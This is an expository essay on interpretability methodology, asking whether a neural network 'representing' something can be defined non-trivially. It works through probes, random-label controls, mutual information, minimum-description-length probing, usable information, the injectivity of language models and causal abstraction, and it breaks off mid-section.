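# Can representation in neural networks be defined without making it trivial?

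## What representation means in a neural network, and when a definition is trivial

In research on neural networks, a representation is an internal state that stands for something, such as the grammatical number of a noun, the position of the pieces on a game board or the truth of a sentence. Interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how trained networks work, has produced many claims that a network represents something. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) re-examines four well-known cases, in which researchers concluded that a language model represents the location of places, the position in a game of Othello, the truth of statements or demographic traits of its user. Philosophers have long argued over what makes a state of a mind or brain represent one thing and not another. In both fields, a useful definition of "represents" has to include some states and exclude others,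 but existing definitions tend to exclude too much or almost nothing.

### Layers, activations, probes and interventions

A neural network computes its output in successive layers. In the simplest design each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by weights, adds constants and applies a non-linear function $\sigma$:

$$a^{(l)} = \sigma\left(W^{(l)}a^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right), \qquad a^{(0)} = x$$

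Here $x$ is the input, and the list $a^{(l)}$ is the activation of layer $l$. Language models have more elaborate layers, but each layer still turns one list of numbers into another. Training adjusts the weights, which start out random. An untrained network with the same architecture is therefore easy to make, and it is a natural baseline for a trained one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network small enough to follow by hand. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if A or B is 1. Suppose X = 1 means "the subject of the sentence is plural" and Y determines the verb, "are" for 1 and "is" for 0. The hidden activations (A, B) are then (1, 1) for plural subjects and (0, 0) for singular ones.

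A probe is a separate classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property of the input from the activations. In this network, the rules "plural if A is 1" and "plural if B is 1" are both right every time. In an intervention, the researcher changes an activation during the computation to see how the output changes. Setting B to 0 on a plural sentence leaves the output as "are", because A is still 1. Setting A to 1 on a singular sentence flips the output from "is" to "are". Because A is 1 on plural sentences, this edit is an interchange intervention, which replaces part of the internal state with its value from another input. A researcher who only switched units off, one at a time, would wrongly conclude that neither affects the verb.

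Probes and interventions therefore support different conclusions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate the limits of each with a chatbot that refuses some requests. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the model may not represent refusal there. If editing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has shown that the edit has this effect under the conditions tested, but has not necessarily found *the* mechanism of refusal.

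### Two uses of the word

Joshi and colleagues assume that representing something requires more than making it decodable. Much of the machine learning literature uses the term "representation" more loosely. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) applies "internal representation of the input" to the combined activation of all a network's hidden units, whatever those units do. In this loose sense, any activation pattern between input and output is a representation, including the pair (1, 1) in the small network.

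Philosophers use the word "representation" more narrowly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) define representations as internal components whose function is to encode information about things outside the system and so to drive appropriate behaviour. A representation in this sense may perform its function badly. The authors suspect that machine learning researchers adopted the word for activation patterns because they presumed that the patterns had such a function.

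Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, also complains of a conflation but draws a different distinction. On a functional conception, representations are mechanisms with identifiable effects on behaviour. On a relational conception, a model represents a target by resembling it or corresponding to it, as a scale model does a bridge. Duede concludes that deep learning models represent their targets relationally only in the way highly idealised models do, with no general reason to think that single units or weights correspond to single aspects of the target. On the functional conception, Duede calls the question of whether they represent at all "a trivial one", since of course they do. But if the answer is settled before anyone examines a particular network, no experiment on that network can bear on it.

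The loose use is harmless in the right context. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts concepts of representation into three levels according to what they require about use. The paper points out that the most permissive level lets computer scientists study the mathematical properties of activations without first settling whether the activations "really are" representations. Problems arise when a researcher obtains a result under the loose use and reports it as if it held under the narrow one.

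### Vehicle and content

In the narrow sense, every representation has a vehicle and a content. The vehicle is the internal state or structure that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In the small network, unit A is a candidate vehicle and "the subject is plural" is a candidate content.

Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature" both for what a network represents and for the part of the network that represents it. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects examples from two influential papers. Olah and colleagues (2020), writing about image classifiers, state that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of something inside the network. They also describe neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", and those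 features are in the picture. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly use "feature" for a property of the input, as when they describe an ideal neuron that fires "only in the presence of a specific visual feature, such as the color red". But they also describe features as directions in activation space.

Researchers still use "feature" in different senses. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as a subspace of a layer's (possibly transformed) activation space, which makes it a vehicle. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes, which makes it a content, and calls the direction that encodes it a "feature vector".

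The distinction between content and vehicle matters because a claim can be right about one and wrong about the other. Whether an image classifier represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things is a question about content, which a researcher might investigate with pictures of hairless dogs and fluffy slippers. Whether the classifier does so with one neuron or with a direction across many is a question about vehicles, which requires measurements inside the network. In the small network, if every plural subject in the data happened to end in "s", the description so far would not determine whether A represents plurality or the final letter.

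### Three ways to be trivial

A full claim of representation has the form "in network *N*, vehicle *v* represents content *c*." A criterion for representation is trivial if we can replace *N*, *v* or *c* with nearly anything and still meet it.

At the most permissive level that Baker and colleagues describe, any non-constant function of some data counts as a vehicle that represents the data, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. By that standard, A, B and A + B all represent the small network's input, and A − B fails only because it is 0 for every input. Calling a state a representation then means only that it varies with the input, which is true of almost every state in a working network.

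A definition can also be trivial because it lets one state represent anything. *Readout Representation* (2025) defines a state $h$ as representing $s$ exactly when $s = \pi(h)$, where $\pi$ is a method of reading a signal off the state. Each state has one content if $\pi$ is fixed in advance, but if any $\pi$ is allowed, one readout can map (1, 1) to "plural" and another can map it to "Tuesday", and the definition gives no reason to prefer either. Probing has the same problem if any probe is allowed. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word type in a vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict the labels from activations. Nobody thinks a language model represents these labels. But Hewitt and Liang note that a "sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data could learn any task" (quoted in *Information-Theoretic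 Probing for Linguistic Structure*, 2020), so if a model represents whatever some probe can decode, it represents the random labels as well as nouns and verbs. They therefore prefer probes that do well on the linguistic task and badly on the random one.

Milder cases are common. Baker and colleagues mention cells in the visual cortex whose firing correlates with an edge in the image, with the boundary between two objects, and with an element of a texture. If carrying information about something is enough to represent it, such a cell represents all three at once, which is too many to help explain what the animal does next.

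A definition of representation can also be trivial because untrained networks satisfy it. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and, using the standard analysis of the time, found spots in its brain that predicted the emotions shown. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after that study, reports a similar result for BERT, a language model from 2018. The experimenters trained linear probes to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, using each layer of BERT and of 100 copies whose weights they had reset at random. On every layer of the trained model, the probes did much better than chance, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. So a linear probe can beat chance on a network that has learned nothing. This is probably because a random network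 still gives different words different activations, so a probe can detect the words that indicate a reviewer's opinion.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) had already noted a similar result, the "surprisingly strong performance" of probes on randomly initialised models. Tests that rely on interventions can be trivial in the same way. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves this for nearly any network.

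A randomised copy sometimes does worse than the original. In the salmon experiments, BERT's middle layers beat their random copies when probed for parts of speech, and the final layers of a small model called Pythia-160m did so when probed for the latitude and longitude of named places. The experimenters caution that a layer that fails to beat its random copies may still carry the information, because much of it is present in the word embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the network starts, and survives random processing. The comparison isolates what training added. Somebody who holds that representing something is just carrying information about it could accept that the random network represents parts of speech too, but could then no longer cite the representation as something the model learned.

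### The dilemma

Making a trivial criterion stricter soon excludes cases that look genuine. Sutter and colleagues describe this problem for tests in which a researcher looks for a map between a network's activations and the variables of a simple algorithm. Every network passes if any map is allowed, but allowing only linear maps assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode properties in linear directions or subspaces of activation space. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some properties are encoded in other ways, and they see no principled way to balance the map's complexity against its accuracy.

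An activation can determine a property that no linear probe can detect. Suppose we change the small network so that A records whether the subject is plural and B records whether the verb is, and consider the property "subject and verb disagree". The activation determines this property exactly, since the subject and verb disagree at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and agree at (0, 0) and (1, 1). A linear probe computes a weighted sum of A and B and compares it with a threshold, so it would need both disagreeing points above the threshold and both agreeing points below it. This is impossible because each pair of points adds up to (1, 1), which means the weighted sums for the two pairs have the same total.

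Someone who insists on linearity can accept this verdict. They would argue that the layer contains the information needed to work out disagreement, and that a later layer represents disagreement once it has worked it out. Baker and colleagues describe vision in similar terms: the signals leaving the retina contain an object's identity, but only further processing puts it into a format that a linear decoder can read. However, a network might store and use a property in a curved code throughout, and the linear criterion would then miss that representation. A more flexible probe would catch it but would also learn random labels more easily, and nothing in the scale from rigid to flexible determines how flexible a probe should be.

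Besides constraining format, a definition can require that the network make causal use of the state, that the state have a function it can fail to perform, or that the match between state and content hold for new inputs. Each requirement rules out some of the trivial cases above, but we also need to check what else it rules out.

### What depends on the answer

People want to act on claims about representation. Williams and colleagues describe the hope that researchers will catch a model lying by comparing its output with its internal states. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) reports training linear probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status on the activations of the chatbot LLaMa2Chat-13B, to find out whether it represents the user. Its authors chose these attributes partly because they influence decisions about hiring,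 loans and college admissions. If an untrained network passed the same test, the result would not explain how the chatbot treats its users, because the score would not depend on what the chatbot had learned.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran that check for truth in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B random weights, took the activations of one layer on true and false statements about animals, and trained four simple probes on 70% of the statements. On the remaining 30%, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking of true statements above false ones. With the trained weights, all four scored 1.0. The comparison covers only one model, one layer and one topic, but it shows that the probes picked up something that training had put there. It doesn't settle the content, which could be truth or a property that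 happens to accompany truth in those sentences. When Bao and colleagues trained the same kinds of probe on affirmative statements in an older model, Llama-2-7B, the probes failed on the negated versions in all six topics tested.

Another possible control, besides an untrained network, is a predictor that sees only the input text. Garg uses this baseline and finds that some of the four claims hold up against it, while the text itself largely explains others. The text could easily be enough to predict a user's traits. Somebody who mentions their grandchildren has disclosed roughly how old they are, and a probe that recovers their age from the activations may be recovering only the mention. The chatbot may still form a model of the user, but the probe would score just as high on such conversations if the chatbot did not.

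## Defining representation by information alone

A probe that recovers a user's age from a mention of grandchildren shows at least that the activations carry information about age. Under the most permissive definition of representation that Baker and colleagues describe, a state need only depend statistically on the property, as long as the dependence is not spurious. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, trace the idea to a long philosophical tradition centered on Fred Dretske and give the usual examples: smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer about temperature.

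The definition has several advantages. It has an exact mathematical form, and it excludes states unrelated to the property. A researcher can also test it by comparing activations with inputs, without knowing how the network uses either.

### Mutual information

Let $T$ be the property and $R$ the activation. The entropy of $T$, measured in bits, is the uncertainty about $T$ before anyone looks at the activation:

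$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a property that never varies has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy $H(T \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once $R$ is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

The mutual information between $T$ and $R$ is 0 exactly when they are independent. In the small network of the previous section, if singular and plural subjects are equally common, plurality has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing unit A's value removes all uncertainty about plurality, so A carries 1 bit of information about it.

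Nobody can calculate mutual information exactly for a real language model, because nobody knows the true probabilities. A probe provides a lower bound. Its average error, measured in bits, cannot fall below $H(T \mid R)$, so subtracting that error from $H(T)$ never overstates the information. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* concludes that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether an accurate probe shows that the activations encode linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. The paper calls this a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn to predict parts of speech from activations only if the activations carry information about them.

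### Why depth and training make no difference

Processing an input cannot add information about it. If $S$ is the input and $f(S)$ is a layer's activation, then $I(T;f(S)) \le I(T;S)$ for any property $T$, a result called the data-processing inequality. Now suppose that the layer is injective, meaning that it never gives two different inputs the same activation. Then some function $g$ recovers the input from the activation, and the inequality applies twice:

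$$I(T;S) \;\ge\; I(T;f(S)) \;\ge\; I(T;g(f(S))) = I(T;S)$$

Because the two ends of the chain are equal, all its terms are equal, so the layer carries exactly as much information about $T$ as the input does.

The derivation assumes nothing about $T$, so it holds for the grammar of a sentence, its truth and the number of times it contains the letter "e". It also assumes nothing about depth or training, so the first layer carries as much information about $T$ as the last, and a network with random weights carries as much as a trained one if both networks are injective. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* gave this proof for BERT, on the assumption that no two words in context receive the same activation. The paper concluded that looking for syntax in the activations is "nonsensical" under its definition of probing, since we know the answer beforehand. Even a perfect probe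 would then teach us only about language, not about the network.

Suppose the input is two independent fair bits, $P$ and $Q$, and let $X$ be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The property "subject and verb disagree" had this form. $X$ is 1 half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. The raw input $(P, Q)$ determines $X$ and therefore carries the full 1 bit. An injective layer gives the four possible inputs four different activations. Each activation, however scrambled, comes from only one input and so determines $X$, which means the layer also carries 1 bit. Under the information definition, the input represents the exclusive-or before the network has computed anything, and a layer that computes it adds no information about $X$.

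The definition excludes some states here. $P$ alone carries 0 bits about $X$, because $X$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever $P$ is. But a unit that computes "$P$ and $Q$" carries 0.31 bits about $X$, even though it is not injective and gives 0 for three of the four inputs. When the unit is 1, $X$ is certainly 0, and when it is 0, $X$ is 1 two times in three. If any dependence is enough, the unit represents the exclusive-or, although it computes a different function.

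Mutual information doesn't depend on how a state encodes a property, so some mistakes don't affect it. Baker and colleagues imagine a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At first the person reaches left for objects on the right. Flipping an image loses no information, so the person's visual system carries as much information about the objects' positions as anyone else's. The definition therefore gives no reason to say that the visual system misrepresents those positions.

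### Whether language models are injective

All this would matter little if real networks discarded most of their input, but *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) counts language models as invertible on the inputs they actually receive. These inputs are strings of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and there are only finitely many strings up to a given length. The paper points out that a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, is not invertible on arbitrary vectors, because its normalisation steps, attention operations and linear maps can each send different vectors to the same result.

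Sutter and colleagues, whose theorem about causal tests also assumes injective layers, prove that transformers with random initial weights satisfy the assumption with probability 1, if we ignore the rounding of numbers in a computer. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, extend the result to trained models of the standard "decoder-only" type, in which each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. Their proof has three steps:

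1. Take two different prompts and measure the squared distance between the activations they produce at the last token. This distance is a very smooth function of the model's weights (a real-analytic one). Such a function is either 0 for all weights or 0 only on a set of weights with no volume, as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area.
2. The first alternative is false, because some weights separate the prompts. For example, we can make the last position attend almost entirely to the first place where the prompts differ. Random initial weights therefore land on a collision with probability 0.
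3. A step of gradient descent, the usual training method, can stretch or bend the space of weights but cannot squash a region with volume into a set without any. Any finite number of training steps therefore leaves the probability of a collision at 0.

Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions. These tests include the rounding that computers do, which the proof leaves out. In the GPT-2 and Gemma-3 families, even the closest pairs of activations were much further apart than the $10^{-6}$ threshold for a collision. The researchers then built an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs a prompt exactly from the activations at all positions of one layer. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. An engineer can still cause collisions by design, for instance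 by giving two vocabulary items the same starting vector or by rounding the numbers coarsely.

The result has limits. An activation at an early token carries no information about later words beyond what can be predicted from the text so far. Other kinds of networks may map different inputs to the same values, as an image classifier does when its final output is just "cat" or "dog". But people who say that a language model represents the syntax or truth of a sentence usually mean a sentence that the model has finished processing. In that case, under the information definition, every layer represents every property that the text determines, both before and after training.

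Actual probes do not find all this information. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* compared the multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. In theory, BERT's activations carry at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's vectors, because they identify both the word and its context. In English, a probe on BERT left 0.23 of 3.61 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech, and a probe on fastText left 0.39. In Turkish, however, the probe on BERT left 0.36 bits and the one on fastText left 0.23, and BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. The paper attributes these theoretically impossible results to the difficulty of training a good enough probe on limited data. A real probe therefore measures both how much information there is and how easily the probe can extract it. The paper recommends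 that researchers define "ease of extraction" but does not offer a definition.

### Random labels as a control

An obvious fix is to count a property as represented only if a suitably limited decoder can find it. Researchers tested the main proposals, from 2019 and 2020, on BERT and ELMo, two language models from 2018. Both are much smaller than current models and their scores are now of historical interest, but anyone who probes a newer model still has to choose a decoder.

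*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* uses the random word labels from the previous section to limit the decoder. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang drew these labels from the 45 real tags, with the same frequencies, so a probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising words. The second task was to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. For its control, they assigned each word type one of three rules: always choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

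They trained the probes on ELMo's first layer, using about 40,000 sentences of English:

| Task and probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Grammatical dependence, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
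| Grammatical dependence, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

For parts of speech, the linear probe seems clearly better, since it is a tenth of a percentage point less accurate but memorises far less. A linear probe had similar accuracy on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) and on an untrained network that processed the same word vectors (96.3%), but its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one. This suggests that the probe relied less on recognising words when it was applied to the trained layer.

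The second task is harder to judge. The flexible probe finds 3.3 percentage points more of the real structure, but its gain on the random rules is even larger. Hewitt and Liang infer that a bilinear function, the closest equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, misses some of ELMo's information about syntax, and they accept that researchers might sometimes prefer the flexible probe. Selectivity measures how badly a probe memorises arbitrary facts about words, but it doesn't determine how selective a probe should be or how much accuracy to give up for greater selectivity.

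*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects to the goal itself, because memorising words is part of knowing a language and it is unclear why a good probe should be bad at it. The two papers also disagree about what the probes' errors show. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the flexible probe often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the flexible probe detected a plural ending and a proper noun separately and then combined them, which would make it a poor guide to what ELMo had combined. Their critics reply that the flexible probe makes fewer errors overall, so a researcher who relies on it will misread the activations less often. The dispute is about how much computation a probe may do itself, which random labels for single words do not measure directly.

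### Charging for the probe's complexity

Instead of banning complex probes, a researcher can make them pay for their complexity. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov imagine that two people both have the activations, and one of them must send the other the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender can use a probe to compress the labels, but the receiver then needs the probe too. The total cost is

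$$L = L(\text{probe}) - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is an activation, $y_i$ its label, and $p$ the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. An inaccurate probe makes the sum expensive, and an intricate one makes the first term expensive. Voita and Titov estimate the total in two ways. The "variational" code prices the probe's weights explicitly. The "online" code sends the labels in growing blocks and has both people retrain the same probe after each block, so a regularity that the probe can learn from few examples makes the message shorter.

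On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on real part-of-speech labels and 91.9% on random ones. The variational code needed 85 kilobits for the real labels and 470 for the random ones. On the word vectors below that layer, accuracy was higher for the random labels, at 96.3% against 93.7%, but the real labels still had the shorter code, at 163 kilobits against 267. The two coding methods broadly agreed. Across the ten probe settings tried on these word vectors, the real labels always had the shorter code, while accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight.

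So description length separates real from random labels more reliably than accuracy does, but it leaves two choices open. The first is the prior, a distribution over weights that the sender and receiver agree on in advance. The length of the variational code depends on the prior, which lets some probes be encoded in fewer bits than others. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) observe in *Pareto Probing* that even for linear probes we can always "hack" the prior to favour the probes we like. The online code has no explicit prior, but it depends on the type of probe and on how the sender and receiver train it. The second choice is a cut-off, because code lengths can rank networks for a given property but don't determine at what length a network starts to represent it. When Voita and Titov randomised ELMo's weights above the word vectors, the variational code for parts of speech on the first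 layer grew from 209 to 273 kilobits, which is still about 41 times shorter than a code that treats all the tags as equally likely. For coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the variational code was even slightly shorter on the randomised second layer than on the trained one, at 54.3 kilobits against 56.8.

*Pareto Probing* treats accuracy and complexity as separate measures instead of combining them. Pimentel and colleagues argue that each is useless as the only goal. Maximising accuracy turns probing into ordinary engineering of a part-of-speech tagger. Minimising complexity favours the crudest input, a "one-hot" code that only identifies the word, because most words usually have the same part of speech wherever they appear. Looking up each word's label in the training data gives 86% accuracy in English. Pimentel's team therefore trained many probes for each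 set of activations and kept the Pareto-optimal ones, those that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity. With complexity measured by the size of the probe's weight matrix, fastText and the one-hot code beat BERT at part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish at every level of complexity.

The authors blame the task for this odd result. When they probed for the full grammatical tree of a sentence, BERT did better in most of the languages. They measured a probe's complexity by how well it could memorise shuffled labels, and scored each representation by the area under its trade-off curve. In English, BERT scored 0.57, fastText 0.40 and random word vectors 0.39. In Marathi, fastText still scored slightly higher than BERT, at 0.27 against 0.25.

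A trade-off curve shows how much more complex a probe must be to gain each extra point of accuracy, which is more informative than one probe's score. But the curve does not mark where representation begins, and researchers must choose how to measure complexity. Pimentel and colleagues consider a matrix's rank, its size, and the capacity to memorise labels, and they warn that the choice affects how much linguistic structure a researcher will find. They call evaluating a probe's complexity "a very open problem". Five years later, Sutter and colleagues wrote that the probing literature had never solved it.

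### Information that a chosen decoder can use

The most general repair changes the definition of information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from intercepted messages in code. By Shannon's measure, an encrypted message carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, because somebody with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. To anyone else it is useless. They therefore fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors and define

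$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$ is the lowest average error, in bits, that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve when it sees $R$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the lowest average error without seeing $R$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. Otherwise, the data-processing inequality can fail, because computation can create usable information, as decryption does. This lets us describe a deep network as making information that was already in its input more usable.

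The exclusive-or example shows the difference. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of linear probes that output a probability. On the raw input $(P, Q)$, such a probe can do no better than output one half every time, for the same reason that no linear probe could detect disagreement between subject and verb.

| Activation | Mutual information with $X$ (bits) | Usable by a linear probe (bits) |
|---|---|---|
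| $P$ | 0 | 0 |
| $P$ and $Q$, as a single unit | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| The raw input $(P, Q)$ | 1 | 0 |
| The raw input plus the unit "$P$ and $Q$" | 1 | 1 |
| The exclusive-or itself | 1 | 1 |

Adding the unit "$P$ and $Q$" raises the usable information from 0 to 1 bit, because the exclusive-or equals $P + Q$ minus twice the unit's value. The mutual information is 1 bit with or without this unit.

This definition is no longer trivial for injective layers, and it matches the intuition that the network has accomplished something by computing the exclusive-or. But the values in the right-hand column depend on the choice of linear probes. If $\mathcal{V}$ also included probes with one hidden layer, the raw input would score 1 bit and the difference would vanish. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states that the amount of usable information depends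 on the predictor's expressiveness as well as on the representation. Xu and colleagues consider it a strength that their measure makes such assumptions explicit. This is a reasonable view for an engineer who knows which predictor will receive the data. To define representation, however, we need to determine how to limit the decoder, and the theory takes that limit, $\mathcal{V}$, as given.

It seems less arbitrary to let $\mathcal{V}$ contain whatever the network's later layers can compute, since those layers take the activations as input. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* hints at this choice when it suggests that simple probes may show whether "downstream consumers" could easily use the information. This would at least tie the decoder to the network under study. However, later layers that could extract a property do not necessarily do so.

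### Decodable but unused

Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate the gap between information and representation with Othello-GPT, a language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes on its activations could tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Even if the model did not represent the board, they argue, a powerful enough probe could read the list of moves off the activations, learn the rules of Othello during its own training and work out the position. If the model is injective, its activations identify the moves, so the probe always has the information it needs to do this. This explanation is less plausible for a simple probe, which has little room for the rules of a game.

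They also raise a possibility that requiring a simple probe does not rule out. The model might track the board in one way while the probe relies on other information in the activations that the model never uses. We can build such a case by adding a unit C to the exclusive-or network that computes $X$, and setting every weight from C to later layers to 0. C carries 1 bit about $X$, and the simplest linear probe decodes it without error. By every measure in this section, C is an excellent representation of the exclusive-or, but changing C cannot affect anything the network does. No restriction on the probe could reveal this, because the zero weights come after the layer the probe reads.

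## Adding causal use: how interventions test for a representation

Unlike a probe, an intervention can show that the network never uses unit C. If a researcher replaces C's value with its value on an input with the opposite $X$, the output stays the same.

A definition that requires causal use therefore excludes C. It counts a state as representing a property only if the state carries information about the property and the network uses that information. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) adopt both conditions in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, along with a third from Harding's earlier work, that the state can misrepresent the property.

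A large enough change to almost any working unit will change a network's output, so an effect on the output is not enough to show use. Researchers therefore write down an algorithm that the network might be following. They work out how the algorithm's output would change if one of its variables had a different value, then check whether the network's output changes in the same way when they make the corresponding change inside the network.

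### Matching a network to an algorithm

To make this comparison, researchers describe both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from those of other variables. The variables are the units in a network and the quantities computed along the way in an algorithm. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism, in the simplest case with a constant.

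The standard example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or both pairs differ. So (circle, circle, star, star) and (circle, star, square, moon) get a "yes", and (circle, circle, star, moon) gets a "no". Psychologists have given versions of this task to children and animals as a test of abstract reasoning. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

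$$E_1 = [x_1 = x_2], \qquad E_2 = [x_3 = x_4], \qquad E = [E_1 = E_2]$$

The square brackets stand for 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false.

Let $\mathcal{N}_i$ be the network under intervention $i$, and let $\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{N}_i)$ be the values of all its variables at the end of the computation. The algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ is a causal abstraction of the network if some function $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and some function $\omega$ translates interventions, so that

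$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{N}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{A}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. In other words, intervening on the network and translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. This is close to David Chalmers's proposal that a system implements a computation when the causal relations among its parts mirror the computation's structure.

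In a constructive abstraction, $\tau$ computes each variable $Z$ of the algorithm separately. A function $\pi_Z$ turns the activations of a group of units, $\Pi_Z$, into a value of $Z$. No unit belongs to two groups, and some units may belong to none. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, derive several other versions of causal abstraction from a single general definition, and note that researchers have not agreed on which version suits which situation.

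### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a network that solves the hierarchical equality task for inputs of 0 and 1. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer computes

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3)$$

If the first pair matches, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0. If it differs, one of them is 1. Write $p = h_1 + h_2$ and $q = h_3 + h_4$, so that $p$ is 1 when the first pair differs and $q$ is 1 when the second pair does. The second hidden layer then holds $\max(0, p - q)$, $\max(0, q - p)$, $p$ and $q$. The output unit adds these up with weights of 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

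$$y = \max\big(0,\; |p - q| - 0.99(p + q)\big)$$

An output of 0 means "yes" and a positive output means "no". If both pairs match, $y$ is 0. If both differ, the sum is −1.98, so $y$ is again 0. If only one pair differs, $y$ is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The last two weights have to be negative, because with +0.99 two differing pairs would give 1.98, which means "no". The larger network in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), from which this one is simplified, also subtracts these terms.

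To match the network to the algorithm, we assign $h_1$ and $h_2$ to $E_1$, with $\pi_{E_1} = [h_1 = h_2]$, and assign $h_3$ and $h_4$ to $E_2$ in the same way. The second hidden layer belongs to no variable. In an interchange intervention, the input that the network is processing is called the base, and the input that supplies the replacement values is called the source. Take (1, 1, 1, 0) as the base and any source whose first pair is (0, 1):

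| | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Sum before the cut-off at 0 | Output $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, unedited | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| Base with $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the source | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −1.98 | 0 | yes |

The algorithm changes in the same way. On the base, $E_1$ is 1 and $E_2$ is 0, so $E$ is 0. Replacing $E_1$ with its source value, 0, makes the two variables equal, so $E$ becomes 1. The network and the algorithm also agree for every other choice of base and source, so the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

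Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that such a pair of units represents whether two inputs are the same. They assume that the inputs and the output already have contents, such as shapes and a "yes" or "no". The causal test can then assign a content to the states in between, but it does not explain where the contents of the inputs and output come from.

### Scoring imperfect matches

Real networks seldom match an algorithm exactly, so researchers report the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the two give the same answer. For $n$ pairs of a base $b_j$ and a source $s_j$,

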